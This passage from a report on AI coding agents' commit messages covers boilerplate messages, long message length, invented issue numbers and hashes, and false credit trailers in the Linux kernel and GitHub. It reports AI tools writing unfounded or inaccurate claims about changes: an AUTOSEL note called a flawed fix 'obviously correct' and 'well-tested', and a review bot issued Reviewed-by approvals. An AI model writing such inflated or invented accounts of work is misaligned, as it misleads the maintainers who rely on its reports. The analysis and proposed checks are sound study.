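Agents have also introduced their own low-information messages. VS Code's *GitHub Copilot cloud agent* describes how Copilot's agent, when given a task, immediately opens a pull request with an empty commit and adds the real changes later. The empty commit only sets up the branch. A typical one, from November 2025, is in a repository hosted by Flutter (2025), Google's toolkit for building apps. Its author is "copilot-swe-agent[bot]", and its entire message is "Initial plan".

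Such commits matter after the work is finished because a squash merge keeps their messages by default, so "Initial plan" ends up in the project's main history. Horikawa and colleagues found the line in 26.3% of Copilot's commit messages in February 2026. The share fell to 8.8% by April and later recovered. The share of messages with lists typical of squash merges rose and fell with it, which suggests that the change came from how projects merged Copilot's work.

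These commits may also explain many of Copilot's poor C-Good ratings. Rabbi and colleagues' sample had 282 pull requests by Copilot, and C-Good rejected 364 of the messages in them. If each pull request opened with an "Initial plan" commit and C-Good rejected them all, those 282 commits would account for more than three quarters of the rejected messages. Copilot's descriptions of its actual changes would then score much better than its messages do overall.

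The pull request also begins with provisional text. Until October 2025, Copilot used the developer's prompt as the first title, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). Copilot now generates one from the prompt. When it finishes, it replaces the description with a summary, and since November 2025 it can follow the project's own template, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). If Copilot never finishes, the pull request may keep its placeholder description.

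Replit, a service for writing and running programs in a browser, produces boilerplate commit messages on a larger scale. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 385,668 commits with the phrase "Generated by Replit" in a collection covering more than 180 million repositories up to December 2024. They attribute these commits to Replit automatically saving generated code with a standard message.

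The messages "Initial plan" and "Generated by Replit" come from the design of the products, unlike the stock phrases of earlier generators. The products' makers could therefore remove them without improving the models.

### Why the messages are so long

Current models write seven times as much as people do, which is odd because they have presumably trained on many human commits.

Filtering the training data can't account for much of the difference in length. Dropping the shortest messages raises the typical length, but subject lines in CommitPackFT, a filtered dataset, still average 6.9 words. To get a median of 73 words from projects whose developers typically write 10, a dataset builder would have to discard nearly all the messages. Anthropic might conceivably do that, but there is no sign of it.

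**Instruction tuning** is a more likely cause. This stage of training uses examples of good answers to teach a model to respond to requests, and developers often continue by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Raters who share Xiong and colleagues' views would reward complete messages over short ones. In Lopes and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was already writing messages with a median length of 381 characters, or very roughly 70 words, compared with 19 characters for four generators trained only for this task. The prompt asked ChatGPT for a justification, which accounts for part of the length.

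Haque and colleagues' small experiment with Mistral-7B also supports this. Training the chat model on human commits made its messages shorter, so their original length must have come from something other than human commits.

**The tools' own instructions** mostly encourage short commit messages. A coding agent's *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs (*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, 2025). *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) contains the part about commits, extracted from a version released by March 2026. Under these instructions, the model should look at the project's recent messages, follow their style, and write one or two sentences that focus on the "why" rather than the "what".

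A 73-word message fits into two sentences only if they average more than 36 words each, so Claude Code seems to write messages this long despite its instructions. However, Horikawa and colleagues' commits date from June 2025 to August 2026, and the instructions may have been worded differently for part of that time. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes removing repeated instructions from the prompt for newer models.

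Other tools have similar rules. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) must read the last three commits and put "why" before "what". These rules are sensible when the agent knows the reason for a change but risky when it doesn't, because the diff tends to leave the reason out. gmuse, a small tool that writes commit messages, handles this better. Under its *Prompt Template Reference*, the model should explain why only when the reason is obvious from the diff, and should avoid statements such as "Updated file.py".

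Some tools give their models conflicting instructions about length. The instructions in commitbot, another small tool, call for the shortest accurate message but recommend a summary followed by bullet points for most changes. They allow a one-line message only for fixes, typos and mechanical edits.

**Project rules** can also affect commit messages. Microsoft's *Customize your AI-generated git commit messages* (2025) describes how Visual Studio users can set the number of lines, their length and the style. Many projects also keep a file of instructions for agents. But Horikawa and colleagues compared agents with people in the same repositories, so a project's general rules applied to both. Agents used Conventional Commits prefixes such as "fix:" about as often as people did. Agents apparently follow a project's format but not its usual message length, though special rules asking agents for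 more detail could also explain the difference in length if many projects have them.

The kind of work also affects message length. The median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for people's commits, and bigger changes often need more explanation. Horikawa and colleagues also kept squashed commits in their data, and the message of a squashed commit may contain the text of a dozen earlier ones. People make squashed commits too, but the researchers don't report how much these add to the length of either group's messages.

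Instruction tuning therefore seems to be the main cause, and larger changes and squash merges also seem to contribute, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would give the same diffs to one model before and after instruction tuning, with and without the tool's prompt, and compare the word counts of the commit messages.

### When agent commits become training data

Coding agents now make enough commits to matter to anyone who collects commits for training. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that the agents they could detect were making more than 320,000 commits a month. Between July 2025 and August 2026, Claude Code's signed commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8% of all commits by Claude Code and people in the repositories Horikawa and colleagues studied. Any unsigned commits by Claude Code would add to that share.

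The usual bot filters will miss most commits by coding agents. Searching for "bot" in authors' names would catch "copilot-swe-agent[bot]", but Claude Code normally commits under the developer's own name and adds a trailer to the message. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025, but a search for its account name found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Anyone building a dataset who wants to exclude the rest has to search the trailers, but users can turn these off, and they are not always accurate.

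Length filters will increase agents' share of the remaining messages, although CommitBench's minimum length would remove "Initial plan". That minimum removed 35% of the messages collected for CommitBench. If it removed the same share of human messages from August 2026 and none of Claude Code's, Claude Code's share would rise from 11% to 16%.

Dataset builders can't reliably identify unsigned agent commits afterward. Only a third of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues' best detector flagged were by agents, so filtering with it would discard two human commits for each agent commit. Restricting a dataset to old commits is much safer. CommitPack, for example, stops at the end of 2016, so it contains no commits by today's agents.

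Some dataset builders want agents' commits. Pham and Ghaleb describe AgentPack, a dataset of changes that people made together with agents. Its creators found that the generated messages captured the intent of the changes well, but according to Pham and Ghaleb, the creators measured message quality only by length.

There is a reasonable case for training on such messages, since they include far fewer examples like "fix bug" and most of what a model learns from them about what changed will probably be accurate. The reasons they give for changes are a bigger worry. An invented explanation like the one for the Android change would teach the next model to produce more of them, and it would pass C-Good and every length filter. It is also harder to notice than the missing reason in a message like "fix bug".

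Khosravani and Mockus mention the risk that generated code could degrade the training data of later models, but didn't measure it. Nobody appears to have tested this for commit messages either. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same diffs, one with developers' messages and the other with agents', and then check the explanations each generates for why changes were made, using changes whose history is known.

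## Invented issue numbers, commit hashes and links

Commit messages often end with a number, as in "(#1204)" or "Fixes #1198". A model trained on such messages can learn to put a number there without being able to find out which number is right. An *invented reference* is an issue number, commit hash or link that a model writes without a source. It looks like a real one, and an invented issue number after "Fixes" can make GitHub close an unrelated issue.

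### Where the number comes from

In *Link to the PR in commit messages*, a developer on the LLVM compiler project quotes the subject line "Add example of making a PR with git and GitHub web interface (#65393)". Nobody could work out 65393 from the diff, because GitHub assigned it when the author opened the pull request, after the change was made. Issue numbers don't depend on the code either.

Training rewards a model for predicting that a number comes next, even when it can't predict which number. Suppose 60% of the subject lines in the training data end with a number in parentheses. After "Wait 95 seconds for the payment provider", a program that always takes the most probable continuation will open the parenthesis and write "#". Almost every training message continues with digits from there, so the program writes digits too. The model may not give any particular number a probability above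 1%, but the program has to output one.

*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives an example of this. They trained models on CommitBench, whose builders had replaced issue numbers with placeholders. One generated message was "Bump to X (#X)", where each X stands for a placeholder. The model had learned to write the issue-number suffix from data that contained no issue numbers.

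An assistant that has only the diff is in the same position. A coding agent may have read the bug report and the project's recent commits, so it has real numbers to use and should invent fewer references, but it can copy the wrong one.

### Four kinds of wrong reference

Suppose the issue and pull request numbers in the online shop's project have reached #4800. Issue #4790 is the complaint that the checkout page sometimes hangs for a minute and a half. To fix it, the developers need to make it safe to send a charge twice and then shorten the 95-second wait. One of them asks an agent to do the first step. The agent's pull request could go wrong in four ways.

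An agent may write "Fixes #9127" in a project that has no issue or pull request with that number. This is the easiest mistake to notice, at least until the project's numbering reaches 9127 and the reference points to something else.

**A real but unrelated issue.** The agent writes "Fixes #3127", which happens to be an open request for gift cards.

The developer has mentioned that the payment team tracks the problem as number 212 in its own repository. The agent writes "Fixes #212", which GitHub interprets as entry 212 in the shop's repository instead.

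People make this mistake too. A maintainer describes a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the project with its own issues, in *In a commit that is part of a PR from outside repository*. The contributor had written "fixes #123" about an issue in the fork, but GitHub linked the commit to #123 in the original project. ae (2021) reported a similar accident in the PHP project. A commit message with "Closes php/doc-pt_br#3" correctly closed an issue on GitHub, but PHP's older bug tracker also tried to close its own bug #3 again.

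Agents can also make this mistake by copying issue numbers from the recent commit messages they read for style. Those numbers are real but belong to other changes.

An agent can cite the right issue number but wrongly mark the issue as fixed. For example, an agent writes "Fixes #4790" for a change that is relevant to the issue, but the page will still hang for 95 seconds. "Part of #4790" would have been accurate.

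### Why it isn't enough that #3127 exists

Looking up each number and rejecting those that don't exist would catch #9127, but almost never an invented number below 4800, because issues and pull requests share one sequence and have already taken up nearly all of those numbers. An agent that picked a number between 1 and 4800 at random would nearly always name one that exists, but would have only one chance in 4,800 of naming the right issue.

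According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, the API treats every pull request as an issue. A lookup of issue 3127 may therefore return a pull request, which a program can recognize by its "pull_request" field.

A stricter rule would accept a closing keyword only if the number belongs to an open issue. If the shop's 4,800 entries were 3,000 pull requests, 1,560 closed issues and 240 open ones, the rule would reject 95% of random numbers. It would rarely reject a correct number, since the issue that a change is about to fix is normally still open. But invented numbers may not be random, and if they resemble the numbers in recent commits, more of them will belong to open issues and the rule will catch fewer. The invented numbers it misses are also the most harmful, because they can close an open issue by mistake.

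### What a closing keyword does

If a maintainer merges the agent's pull request into the default branch with "Fixes #3127" in the description, GitHub closes the gift card request. Anyone following the request may assume that the shop now accepts gift cards. A maintainer can reopen the request if somebody notices the mistake.

In a large project, it may take a while for anyone to notice that a report was closed by mistake. In *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, Hernanz (2026) writes that Next.js, a framework for building websites, receives an average of 36 new reports a week and had 2,244 open on August 10, 2026. Before deciding what to do with a report, the team may have to reproduce the bug, test it in several versions, and search years of pull requests and commits. A commit message that says "Fixes" with the wrong issue number closes a report without any of that work, and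 one missing report among 2,244 is easy to overlook.

If the number after the keyword belongs to another pull request, possibly someone else's, merging the pull request that contains the keyword also closes the other one, according to GitHub.

A closing keyword in a commit message is harder to spot than one in a pull request's description. GitHub still closes the issue but does not list the pull request as linked to it, so a reviewer who checks only the list of linked issues will miss the keyword. Even after a squash merge with the default message, a "Fixes #3127" in the seventh of twelve commits would end up on the main branch.

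A wrong issue number can also mislead the next agent. According to VGV Bot's *Issue Context*, when this coding bot responds to comments on a pull request, it looks up the issue named in "Closes #N" in the description and adds it to the model's instructions. If the bot can't fetch the issue, it continues without it. An invented #9127 would therefore do no harm, but #3127, which is a real issue, would add a request for gift cards to the instructions for a payment fix.

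### Commit hashes are easier to check

The Linux kernel's "Fixes:" lines usually give the first 12 characters of a commit's hash. Each character has 16 possible values, which makes about 281 trillion combinations. Even in a repository with two million commits, a random 12-character hash would match one only about once in 140 million attempts. Checking whether a reference exists will therefore catch almost all randomly invented long hashes, but it is a weak test for issue numbers.

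Very short hashes are less safe because an unrelated number can match them. Developers of OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, start their commit messages with a ticket number. Andreuzzi points out in *Confusing visualization of ticket number in commit messages* that when this number matches the start of a commit's hash, GitHub turns it into a link to that commit. The link is then wrong even though the ticket number is correct.

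A hash that doesn't exist may be an ordinary human mistake. Stephen Rothwell reports such mistakes in linux-next, where kernel developers combine their upcoming changes. In November 2025, a "Fixes:" line gave the hash 26873eb26c45, which did not exist. Rothwell suggested 26873e3e7f0c, a commit with the same title (*linux-next*, 2025). The two hashes share their first six characters, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million times, so someone or some tool must have started from the correct hash and got the rest wrong.

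The title made that mistake easy to fix. In a January 2026 case in *linux-next* (2026), the hash did not exist and the quoted title was almost the same as the new commit's. Rothwell couldn't tell which earlier commit the author meant, and the author admitted getting the line wrong. Rothwell doesn't blame a language model in either report.

A log of automated checks from netdev, the kernel's networking developers, includes three fixes that cite the same missing hash, c59ca4b5b0c3. The commit probably existed once. If a developer revises a commit before sending it on, Git gives it a new hash, and references to the old one stop working.

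Issue references rarely include anything to check the number against. If developers and agents wrote "Part of #4790 (checkout page hangs)", a reader could see when the number and the description didn't match. The description would also help when someone mistyped the number.

### The "fake" links in a kernel patch

In July 2025, kernel developers complained about false links in a note written by a language model. The original emails show a different fault.

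The maintainers of older kernel versions copy selected fixes into them from the current version. Sasha Levin finds candidates with a program called AUTOSEL, which by July 2025 included a model's explanation of why each fix should be copied. On July 7, in *PM*, an email thread about power management, Levin (2025) proposed copying a fix for computers that failed to go to sleep when memory was short. The fix's commit message gave the full web addresses of two bug reports. In the explanation below it, the model shortened them to "ROCm/ROCK-Kernel-Driver#174" and "freedesktop.org/drm/amd#2362".

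Biederman (2025), in *PM*, put the short and full versions side by side and called the short ones "completely junk" unless the reader knew to look further up for the originals. Levin (2025), in *PM*, had sent the model's explanation without reading it. Levin agreed that it was flawed, promised to label such notes in future, and suspected that line wrapping had broken the links.

Almost three weeks later, Machek (2025), in *Sasha Levin is halucinating, non human entity, has no ethics*, cited the thread as an example of confusion caused by a model's hallucinations, including "fake http links". This is an overstatement, because the note contained no http links and both issue numbers were correct. "ROCm/ROCK-Kernel-Driver#174" is GitHub's usual short form for an issue in another repository, which works as a link on GitHub but not in a plain email. The other reference was missing part of its address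 and was useless as a link. The model had miscopied two real references rather than inventing them.

The rest of the note was worse, describing the change as "obviously correct" and "well-tested". Rafael Wysocki, who had accepted the change into the kernel, later had to repair it twice. He explains in *PM* that the change let the system use swap, the disk space that supplements its memory, before all the necessary devices were ready. It also removed a safeguard from hibernation, and he warned in *PM* that this "may lead to serious breakage". A reviewer could have traced both bug reports, found them real and relevant, and still been misled by the note.

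### How often it happens

No published study seems to have measured how often models invent issue numbers or commit hashes, and there doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of a model doing so. Still, the mechanism makes such inventions likely, and the accidents with human-written references show what they could do. Several studies have examined closely related questions.

**False messages in general.** Liu and colleagues (not the team that built the copying program in 2018) had three fine-tuned models each write messages for 268 diffs from CommitBench. They then checked the messages for hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the diff or have no basis in it. Two of the models, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, had seven or eight billion parameters, and the third, CCT5, had 220 million. The researchers counted hallucinations in 14.2% of Qwen2.5's messages, the lowest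 rate of the three models. The highest rate was 21.6%.

These figures can't include invented issue numbers, because the training data had placeholders instead of real ones. The paper counted "Bump to X (#X)" as uninformative but not as a hallucination. That is reasonable for a placeholder, but a model trained on unmasked messages would have had to write actual digits there.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. In two practice rounds, the two labelers' agreement on commit messages (kappa) was only 0.30 and then 0.38, though discussion raised it to 0.96. One of the published examples also looks mislabeled. CCT5 described a change as a fix "for protocol version 3", which the researchers say is wrong because the change added support for versions below 3. But the diff keeps the old code for those versions and adds new code for version 3 and later, and the developer's message also mentions version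 3.

Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic measures for detecting hallucinations. Some compared the generated message with the developer's message or the diff. Others measured a model's confidence in each word, or which parts of the diff influenced it. The best single measure had an AUC of 0.62, and a combination of measures reached 0.75. The combination classified 78% of the messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have done about as well, since most messages contained no hallucination.

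A model's confidence might work better as a check on numbers than on whole messages. The model should be nearly certain of each digit when it is copying a number, but spread its probability over many digits when it has no source for one. This check would help catch an invented #3127 but not a #212 copied from the wrong repository. It couldn't be tested on Liu and colleagues' masked data.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by agents and rated 406 (1.7%) as highly inconsistent. Their score compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, the file types it mentions with those in the diff, and its wording with the type of task. The score does not check references, so a payment fix would get the same score with "Fixes #3127" as with "Part of #4790".

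The 1.7% figure is probably too low, even for the problems it covers. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labeled by hand, the score found only 55% of the clearly inconsistent ones, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not clearly inconsistent.

**Vulnerability identifiers.** Public databases give each known security hole an identifier such as CVE-2024-3567. In *Who Said CVE?*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) found 90 mentions of such identifiers by coding agents, in 34 pull requests, compared with 2,302 by people and 5,345 by bots. They searched for text in the right format and studied how people and programs used it, but did not report whether each identifier was correct, so the counts could include invented ones.

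**References between pull requests.** *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,010 references to agents' pull requests. Agents made only 88 of these, and 84 of the 88 pointed to earlier work by the same agent. The researchers read all 88 and found an ordinary reason for nearly all of them, such as fixing or extending the earlier change.

This is mildly reassuring, since a reference to a random pull request would have been hard to explain. But the researchers found the references through GitHub's record of events on the referenced pull request, so they would have missed any reference to a number that doesn't exist. They also excluded references to ordinary issues and to people's pull requests.

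Researchers could measure the problem directly fairly easily if they extracted every "Fixes #N" from a sample of agents' pull requests, looked up the numbers, and had people compare each issue with the change. To separate invented numbers from copied ones, they would also need to know what text the agent had received.

### Checking a reference

A reviewer, or the tool that runs the agent, can check a reference before merging:

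1. **Resolve it.** Look up the number in the repository that the change belongs to, and note whether it is an issue or a pull request. Look up a hash in Git, and open a link. A broken link isn't proof of invention, because links decay.
2. **Compare the title and files.** An issue titled "Support gift cards" doesn't fit a change to client.py. For a hash, compare the quoted title with the real one, and check that the earlier commit touched the code that the new one repairs.
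3. **Find the source.** Search the developer's request, the bug report and anything else the agent read. If the number appears nowhere, the agent made it up, even if it happens to fit. If it does appear, check which repository and which change it referred to.
4. **Otherwise leave it out.** If any of these steps fails, remove the reference.

The table shows how the shop's four wrong references would fare.

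| Reference | Exists? | Title and files fit? | In the text the agent read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixes #9127" | no | nothing to compare | no |
| "Fixes #3127" | yes | no | no |
| "Fixes #212" | yes | no | yes, but about another repository |
| "Fixes #4790" | yes | yes | yes |

The last one passes every step. To catch it, somebody has to read the issue and decide whether the change resolves all of it. If it doesn't, the word "Fixes" should be removed and the issue number kept.

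Reviewers used to have difficulty finding the source of a reference in a commit message, because they rarely knew what the agent had read. Since March 2026, commits by Copilot's agent have included a trailer linking to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Someone with access to the log can search it for a number such as "3127".

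Tools can do some of this automatically. tianpan.co's *The Pull Request Your Coding Agent Opened That Closed a Real One* (2026) describes an agent whose pull request closed a colleague's, which had 72 review comments. The story doesn't identify a project, so it isn't evidence that this has happened. But its main suggestion is sensible. Before an agent's description is posted, a tool would remove the closing keyword from any number the agent wasn't given as a confirmed target. The number can stay as a plain reference, and a person can restore the keyword.

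Projects can also include the repository's name in issue references. The Rust project has a bot that rewrites "Fixes #123" as "Fixes org/repo#123", according to Rust Forge's *Issue Links*. This prevents a change from closing the wrong issue when developers copy it into another repository. The bot would not correct a number that was already wrong.

It is probably safest for the model not to write the issue number at all. A tool that starts an agent on issue 4790 already has the number and can insert it with ordinary code, just as GitHub adds "(#1204)" in a squash merge. The model can still use the issue to explain the change. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) gives a model the issue's title and body along with the diff, so it has a real source for the problem it describes.

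This doesn't help when nobody has told the tool which issue the change belongs to. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that searches the tracker, links any issue it rates as relevant enough, and lets the author correct the links before submitting. The author's check is essential because a change can be relevant to an issue without fixing it. The agent would correctly find #4790 for the shop's change, but "Fixes" would still be wrong.

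Omitting a doubtful issue number loses little by ordinary standards, since up to 52.4% of bug-fixing commits lack a link to an issue, according to earlier work that the same proposal cites. But the message should then describe the problem in words. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) gives an example from Apache Isis, a Java framework, where a bug report described memory errors caused by repeatedly creating the same kind of object. A model's message for the fix mentioned only that it updated a library. When the researchers used a standard program to match the report with the commit that fixed it, that commit ranked 249th.

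## Wrong credits to people and tools

The full message for the payment fix ends with "Reported-by: Dana Okafor". If a model made up that name, the message credits somebody who doesn't exist, or a real person who has never used the shop. A trailer like this can also credit a tool that did nothing, and a message can omit a tool that wrote the whole change. Models write some of these lines, but the software around them often adds the rest. The lines added by software are not evidence about the model.

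### What each trailer asserts

**Co-authored-by** names someone who wrote part of the change alongside the commit's main author. GitHub shows both as authors. Kernel developers use "Co-developed-by" for this, and normally each co-developer must also sign off on the patch.

**Signed-off-by** is a legal statement in which the signer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), mainly that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Maintainers who pass a kernel patch along add their own lines, so the sign-offs also record the patch's route.

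**Reviewed-by** gives a named reviewer's opinion that the change is appropriate and has no serious problems left.

**Reported-by** credits whoever found the problem. It implies nothing about the quality of the fix, and kernel developers have used it to credit automated tools for years.

**Assisted-by** discloses that a tool helped to make the change. The kernel project required it for part of 2026.

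If Dana Okafor reported a problem, a developer can truthfully write "Reported-by: Dana Okafor" without asking Dana. "Reviewed-by: Dana Okafor" is true only if Dana read the patch and approved it. A sign-off is stricter because Dana has to take legal responsibility for the submission.

### A bot's "Reviewed-by"

Sashiko uses a language model to review kernel patches and emails the results to developers. In May 2026, it began to approve patches with its own Reviewed-by lines. On May 16, Kozlowski (2026) demanded in *Stop false review statements* that it stop doing so.

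Kozlowski argued mainly from the wording of the kernel's rules. The definition of the Reviewed-by tag begins "By offering my Reviewed-by: tag, I state that", and it describes the tag as a statement of opinion. Kozlowski argued that a tool can't state an opinion and that a reviewer, in ordinary English, is a person.

Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that the kernel had a policy on contributions made with AI but no rule against reviews by AI. He said he would ignore Kozlowski's objection in his own area until there was such a rule. He added that Sashiko had found many real bugs, some in patches that people had already approved, and that he trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

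They also disagreed about how accurate the bot was. Kozlowski estimated that 80% to 90% of its reports were false alarms, while Roeck estimated that 80% to 90% were correct. Both could be right about the patches they had seen. Tabba (2026) writes in *Citation Needed* that Sashiko finds real bugs but also reports nonexistent ones when it reviews a hard part of the kernel.

Neither percentage helps much in judging the tag, though. Sashiko sent a Reviewed-by line when it had found nothing wrong, so a maintainer who relied on the line would need to know how many bugs the bot misses. A bot that never raised a false alarm could still approve many broken patches.

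Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains software that kernel developers use to handle patches, had a more practical objection. People who add themselves to a commit accept continuing responsibility for it, and many tools copy them on later emails about the code. Copying a bot would waste those emails or frustrate someone waiting for an answer. Jani Nikula pointed out that changes to parts of the graphics code must involve at least two people, and that a Reviewed-by line is one way to show this.

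Laurent Pinchart compared the bot to an inexperienced reviewer. Maintainers already ignore some people's tags and trust other people's enough not to look at the patch themselves. A beginner's tags may be of little use at first, but beginners learn from feedback and the bot doesn't.

Jonathan Corbet, who had written the disputed definition, did not fully support either reading. Automated reviewers weren't a concern at the time, so the text did not address them. But Corbet and the others who agreed to the definition had people in mind, and extending it to bots seemed "a stretch".

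The practical dispute lasted less than eight hours. Roman Gushchin, who was responsible for the tags, explained that they were meant to show maintainers whether a review had finished without a visit to Sashiko's website. He had picked Reviewed-by as the most obvious form and wasn't attached to it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suggested an ordinary sentence with a link, which other software would not parse as a trailer. Gushchin agreed and paused the tags.

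The operator's choice therefore led the bot to make a statement that only a person can make. The tag is no evidence of whether the language model behind the bot, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed those patches well or badly.

Gushchin had also asked why Reviewed-by should be different when tools already appear in Reported-by lines. Kroah-Hartman answered that a report shows that a problem exists. Developers can confirm a reported bug, whatever found it, but they can't confirm a bot's approval without reviewing the patch again. Chehab (2026) made a similar distinction in the same thread. If a tool finds a real bug in code that is already merged, the fix should carry Reported-by. If it finds a fault in a patch still under review, the author can mention that in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches.

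### People who had no part in the change

A model could write a false Reviewed-by line in much the same way as it invents an issue number. The most probable name will often belong to a real, busy maintainer.

Looking up the name would then prove nothing, and a false tag could do more harm than a wrong number. If Pinchart is right that some reviewers' tags persuade maintainers not to read a patch, a false tag in one of their names could get unreviewed code into the kernel. An invented email address would do less damage, but other tools would copy it on messages about that code.

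An agent should add a name only if it appears in something the agent has read, such as the bug report or an email that offers the tag. It should also get the person's role right. It shouldn't credit someone with reporting the bug just because they commented on Dana's bug report, or with approving the patch just because they asked a question about it.

The kernel's guide to submitting patches, quoted in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, says developers must not put private addresses from the project's bug tracker into tags unless the person has used the address in earlier contributions. An agent that copied Dana's address from a bug report could break this rule even though it credited the right person.

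CommitBench leaves out lines that thank people, and filtering training data this way may reduce wrong credits a little. But models also learn from whole repositories, which probably contain many trailers.

Software can also give people too much credit. Copilot's agent commits under its own account, so a co-author line in one of its commits will often name a person, presumably whoever assigned the task or edited the result. If that person only wrote "set the timeout to 95", calling them a co-author overstates their contribution. GitHub would still have good reason to record the name, because somebody has to answer questions about the change.

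### Credits that software adds

Editors and agents can add a tool's name to a commit automatically, and the defaults vary. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code's default for listing Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Two developers could therefore use Copilot in the same way and get different trailers because one had updated the editor. Users and administrators can turn off Cursor's trailer, and Claude Code's users can replace its attribution with any text.

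Any default for crediting an editor's AI assistant is likely to be wrong for some commits. An editor that credits the assistant on every commit will do so even when the developer typed the whole change by hand. If the editor adds the credit only after the developer has accepted a suggestion, its makers have to decide whether one completed variable name is enough.

Squash merging can make a correct credit misleading, even when neither the model nor the developer made a mistake. If a pull request contains one commit by Claude Code and eleven by a developer, Claude Code's trailer can end up on a combined commit that the developer mostly wrote.

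These credits also promote products, which irritates some developers. The standard phrase "Generated by Replit" names a company but doesn't show how much its model wrote. In 2025, the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski argued that naming AI tools in the permanent history was free advertising (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*).

Sometimes a model types the line because a person has told it to. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, describes teaching an agent to add notes on how a developer had used it. One of the results was:

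```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Ryabitsev decided to include a trailer and chose its format. The agent supplied the words in brackets, so a false entry there would be evidence about the model. If it wrote "tests" without having written any, that would be a mistake that a fixed trailer can't contain. This format is more useful to a reader than a product name, but somebody has to check the entries.

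### How the kernel adopted and dropped "Assisted-by"

Kernel developers' argument about disclosure began with a patch written by a language model that nobody had mentioned. Sasha Levin, who later sent the note with the mangled bug links, gave a talk about the patch in June 2025. Steven Rostedt had accepted it without knowing that a model wrote it, and found out from a news article. In the discussion of Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag*, he wrote that if he had known, he would have looked more closely and caught a very minor mistake.

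Gilbert's patch would have required a "Generated-by" line whenever a tool wrote a substantial part of a change. The rule covered older tools as well as language models. Gilbert gave several reasons:

- People worried about copyright could trace generated code.
- Teams that built good tools would get credit for them.
- Developers who had to admit using AI might check its output more carefully.
- If a tool kept making one kind of mistake, maintainers could find its other patches.
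- Projects that ban generated code would know what not to copy from the kernel.

Ryabitsev wanted this information in the cover letter instead. He thought a tool's name was of little use in the permanent record without the version, the prompt or the context. Kees Cook at first asked what anyone would do with a standard tag, but later accepted that it would help if the project ever had to find every patch from one tool.

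Rostedt suggested crediting a tool whenever a human who had helped as much would be credited. Cook pointed out that this could lead to using Co-developed-by, the kernel's tag for a second developer. That tag goes together with a sign-off, which a language model can't give because it can't acknowledge the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Levin proposed using Co-developed-by without a sign-off for the tool, and then tried it on a patch. In the discussion that followed, David Hildenbrand suggested a separate tag, Assisted-by.

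Nobody found a clear rule for how much help deserves credit. Levin gave the example of a program that checks Rust code. It can print a warning with a suggested correction or apply the correction itself. It seems odd to credit the program only when it applies the correction, since the resulting code is the same.

After the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of leading Linux kernel developers, Levin's *[PATCH] README: add AI Coding Assistants section* recorded the consensus. The first published rule, in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, was to give the agent's name, the model's version and any specialized analysis tools. In its example, "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", coccinelle and sparse are older tools that don't use AI. In March 2026, Corbet's *[PATCH] docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* added the requirement to the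 kernel's main guide for contributors because many of them hadn't seen it.

A few months after the rule was introduced, on July 1, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed reducing the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models advertised proprietary products and added little information. This would stop the advertising, but it would also remove one of the better reasons for having a tag, since nobody could use "LLM" to find all the patches from a faulty tool.

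The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, partly because not everyone followed it. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that the same is true of every kernel rule. Pinchart (2026) quotes their exchange in the same thread. Kroah-Hartman also wanted to keep the tag, so that reviewers would know to review the patch differently from one that only a person had made, but its exact wording didn't matter to him.

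Hildenbrand (2026), who had suggested Assisted-by a year earlier, no longer found it much help in daily work. He couldn't tell from a missing tag whether the author had used a model, and the tag itself didn't show what the model had done. Authors weren't responsible for every missing tag, since Corbet mentioned in the discussion of Brauner's patch that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines before applying patches.

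The shorter form was in the Linux kernel documentation by September. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the 2026 Maintainers Summit agreed on October 8 to abandon the tag. Of the 18,533 changes in the release then in preparation, 1,884 (about 10%) had an Assisted-by line. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't mention using them because they feared a hostile reaction.

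The two percentages measure different things, since a developer may use a model for one patch in twenty, or only to check spelling. Airlie was also guessing. Still, the gap is so wide that a missing tag can't have been strong evidence that no model was used.

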